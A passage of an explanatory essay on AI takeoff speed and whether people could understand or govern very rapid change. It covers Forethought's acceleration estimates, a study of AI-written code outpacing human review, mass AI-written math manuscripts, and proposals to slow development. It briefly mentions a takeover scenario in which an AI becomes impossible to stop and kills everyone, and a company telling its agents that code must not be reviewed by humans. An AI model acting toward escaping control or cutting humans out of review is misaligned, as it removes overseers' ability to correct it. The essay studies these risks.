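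Even the fast side of this test is much slower than change in days. With K = 30, people would still have a horizon of almost five years in an economy that doubled every year.

Yudkowsky rejects the test because he doubts that output would show what was coming. In his main scenario the economy keeps growing by about 5 per cent a year until an AI kills everybody within seconds. His objection doesn't depend on this extreme forecast, because output measures what people produce and sell, and an AI could become impossible to stop before it had sold very much.

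The word "slow" can also mislead. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reviews a model by Tom Davidson, who studies the pace of AI progress. Many people would place the model on the slow side of this debate, but in it AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. The review compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

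### How long each round of improvement takes

How quickly AI could improve itself depends partly on delays that greater intelligence can't easily remove. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, designs better chips, or runs the robots that build more chips. Training a new leading model takes about three months. Bringing a new chip technology into factories and producing a large stock of chips takes many months, and building a new factory takes years. They conclude that an extremely sudden intelligence explosion is unlikely, but add that AI might shorten the delays.

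A hard takeoff of 100 hours would be too short for even one training run unless training became about 22 times faster. Davidson and his co-authors estimate that software improvements alone could bring about four more jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 before reaching effective physical limits. If each jump needed one training run at the present speed, all four would take a year. Some improvements could come faster, because adjusting a model after training takes much less time than training it, and Vinge's lucky experiment would have to succeed only once. In most versions of this process, though, people would have months to notice if the developer told them.

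Davidson and colleagues put the chance that the software loop would speed up over time at about 50 per cent, rising to about 90 per cent with all three loops running. Both figures leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

### Forty years in one presidential term

Forethought's case for a century of technological progress in a decade depends on the supply of researchers. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while on recent trends AI research effort would be growing about 25-fold a year by the time it matched the human total. Forethought describes this as hundreds of times faster, which is right for yearly percentages, but the ratio of continuous growth rates is about 80. The conclusion holds on either measure, because Forethought estimates that a century of progress in ten years requires total research effort to grow about 600-fold, and in its conservative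 scenario effort grows ten-million-fold.

Forethought accepts that particle accelerators and drug trials can't speed up as much as thinking can, but argues that overall progress is an average across fields, so a few slow fields need not hold it back. The argument requires AI that can do nearly all the thinking human researchers do, and nobody knows when that will exist.

To illustrate a tenfold acceleration, Forethought compresses the events since 1925 into a tenth of the time. The Second World War would last about seven months, and the Manhattan Project would start three months before Hiroshima. The Cuban missile crisis would take 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote afterwards that if those involved had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably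 have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

The table applies the same arithmetic to ordinary procedures, showing how many years' worth of technological progress at the usual rate would happen during each one.

| Procedure | Usual length | If a century of progress takes ten years | If it takes one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US president's term | 4 years | 40 years | 400 years |
| The US case against Google over search, from complaint to remedies | 4 years 10 months | 49 years | 490 years |
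| The EU's AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 3 years 3 months | 33 years | 330 years |
| School, from age 5 to 18 | 13 years | 130 years | 1,300 years |

The Google case had a mild form of this problem even at the ordinary pace of change. The government sued in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared. By the time the judge ruled on remedies in September 2025, he had to consider whether AI chatbots were starting to compete with search engines. If change had been ten times faster, his task would have been like ruling in 2025 on a complaint from 1976. At that speed, a president who took office with the technology of 1985 would finish a four-year term with the technology of 2025.

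These figures count discoveries, but the buildings, factories and habits people encounter every day would change more slowly. Institutions can also act quickly when they have to. In March 2020 the US Congress drafted and passed a relief package of about $2 trillion in little more than a week. But legislators were already familiar with unemployment benefits, and they could not have kept up that pace for ten years.

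Individuals run out of time as well. A doctor might spend four hours of a forty-hour week keeping up with her field. If the field moved ten times as fast, keeping up in the same way would take all forty hours and leave none for patients. Forethought compares tenfold acceleration to ordinary progress in a world where everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The doctor could specialise further, as scientists have done for generations, but then she would understand a smaller part of medicine.

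People can catch up much faster than the world changed if somebody teaches them. Hiroo Onoda missed 29 years of change in Japan while he was in the jungle, and he seems to have understood the country within about a year of coming home. But he could learn from people who already understood it, and when change is very fast, there may be no such people.

### Would anyone notice?

Kelly thinks people inside a great transition can't perceive it. In The Technium, he illustrates this with a story about cavemen round a fire, one of whom realises that they are all talking, while the others are more interested in food. Language changed the rules of human life, but people acquired it gradually and noticed no sudden change. Kelly expects the next century to seem similarly ordinary, and thinks people will recognise the change only after it has happened.

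Stewart Brand (1999), who founded the *Whole Earth Catalog*, thought that accelerating technology could pull society apart, much as a black hole's gravity stretches the body of a traveller who falls in. In his essay, also called *The Singularity*, he wrote that some people would keep up with the newest technology and move out of sight of the rest, who would feel its effects without being able to see it. Only people near the leading edges of technology would understand the world.

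Kelly's picture fits slow transitions. Language took many generations to develop, and children learned it from people who could already speak. People would certainly notice a transition that took 100 hours, because it would disrupt their daily lives. Brand's picture fits a change that reaches some people years before others, but it assumes that the people it reaches first understand what they are doing. Different people are also ahead in different fields, and a chip designer may know no more about gene therapy than anyone else.

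Both could be right about different people, because noticing a change is different from understanding it. A retired teacher might be astonished by AI agents and still understand quite well what they do once her granddaughter has explained. A programmer who works with them all day might find each new version unremarkable while understanding less and less of the code he approves, and so fall behind without seeing any sign of it in his work.

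A third possibility is that most people would see very little of the change. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford suggested in 1998 that a small group might pass beyond view while most of humanity barely noticed. He added that the group would still depend on everyone else for power and other physical necessities.

### When a company doubled its output

Programming offers some early evidence about the people closest to the change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. Pull requests are proposed changes to the code that a colleague normally reads before they take effect, and the company used the number of them to measure productivity. In June 2025 its chief technology officer announced that engineers should double their productivity with AI within a year. Developers'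 output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI and kept rising with practice, and the company reached its target in the tenth month.

The company's capacity to review changes did not grow as fast as the number of changes. Each reviewer handled about twice as many as before and increasingly approved them without comment. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more changes than human review. By the end of the study, the company was labelling about 90 per cent of changes as written by AI.

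Engineers reversed or repaired changes about as often as before, so the study found no sign that the code had got worse. But the company had come to rely on code that fewer people had read closely. The study covered one company, whose developers chose when to start using AI, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The company also did not limit their use of AI tools, which probably makes it a more extreme case than most.

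The study counts against More's argument that people would hold machines to a human pace. Human review is the kind of step that should slow machines down, but when it began to delay work, the company kept its speed and handed much of the reviewing to machines. A doubling of output was enough to cause this, far less than the tenfold acceleration that Forethought describes.

Programmers disagree about whether this is a problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that sees human review as the bottleneck keeping AI from delivering its promised productivity. The software company StrongDM even instructs its AI agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans". The other camp insists that people must stay accountable at every step. But as the volume of code grows, reviewers can tire and start to skim it or skip it.

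He and colleagues mention "cognitive debt", a useful name for what may be building up. The software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey uses the term for developers' loss of understanding of their own code. Like other debt, it can be painless for a while. A company could run well for years on software that nobody there understands, and run into trouble only when the software fails in a way that its AI tools can't repair.

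### 722 manuscripts in one evening

Mathematicians faced a more abrupt version of the problem in October 2026, when OpenAI put 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model online in one evening. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. Most results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing on average.

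Experts normally need months or even years to review a major result, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. One person who spent only a month on each family of papers would need 31 years to review the whole set. Mathematicians can share the work, but for some of these results only a handful of people know the subject well enough to help.

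Computers can do some of the checking. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI also released many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step. Mathematicians can then be confident that a theorem is true before any of them understands why, as long as somebody has checked that the Lean statement matches the intended theorem. Some manuscripts have no Lean version, and OpenAI says that some of these may contain errors.

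Many mathematicians think understanding is the point of the subject. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had warned in an open letter that the AI industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. After the October release, a group called the Association for Human Mathematics asked researchers to suspend their work with OpenAI and described the publication of 700 files at once as a display of power, not scholarship (Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*). Others expected the results to speed up discovery.

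Even experts have had trouble judging the pace. Mediafax reports that Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, had earlier said he was surprised by how quickly AI was improving. He estimated that it had gone from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher within the year.

An unread proof usually does no harm. Mathematicians could spend ten years on these manuscripts and few people outside the subject would notice, but an unread change to a company's software may start running the same day. So a growing backlog matters most where people or machines act on results that nobody has understood.

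### Could AI explain itself fast enough?

If nobody else understands the changes well enough to explain them, people might ask AI. It can explain the same thing repeatedly and start from whatever the reader already knows. Some chess grandmasters improved by studying AlphaZero's games, which suggests that people can learn some of what a stronger system has discovered.

When OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems in August 2026, it released a Lean certificate for each argument and the model's own narration of its thinking, according to the company's statement in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* adds that the company takes responsibility for the correctness of the proofs, although the model produced the arguments. Lean can help confirm that a proof is correct, but it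 can't check the narration. A fluent explanation might omit the hard part of a proof or get it wrong, and the readers who most need the explanation are the least able to notice.

Reading speed also sets a limit. Someone reading sixteen hours a day at 300 words a minute would read about 1.2 million words in the 100 hours of a hard takeoff, or about a dozen long books. A good historian could outline the twentieth century in that many. So a person with an excellent and honest explainer might understand the outline of a century of change that took 100 hours. But she would have done nothing except read and sleep, and she would finish only when the change was over, too late to object to any of it.

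In his 2005 notes, Vinge favoured research on amplifying human intelligence, partly because it might let researchers keep up as the runaway approached. He admitted that this might not slow the transition, but thought it could allow some thoughtful control over it.

Decisions are probably harder to speed up than understanding, because people have to reach them together. Jurors have to hear both sides and persuade one another, and at least two governments have to agree on a treaty. Forethought expects AI advisers to help significantly, but still thinks the speed of human brains and the timetables of institutions will slow decisions down.

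### Slowing the change instead

The other way to close the gap is to slow AI development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for this in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The proposal makes most sense as a claim about institutions, namely that evaluators and governments need more time than competition between developers allows.

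People mainly disagree about whether everyone has to slow down. Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would let in evaluators too. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. A company or country that slows down alone may fall behind, which is why two of Amodei's three steps need other people's agreement. Such agreements usually take years. A partial slowdown would still help. If a century of progress took twenty years instead of ten, a president would face twenty years' worth of progress in a four-year term instead of forty.
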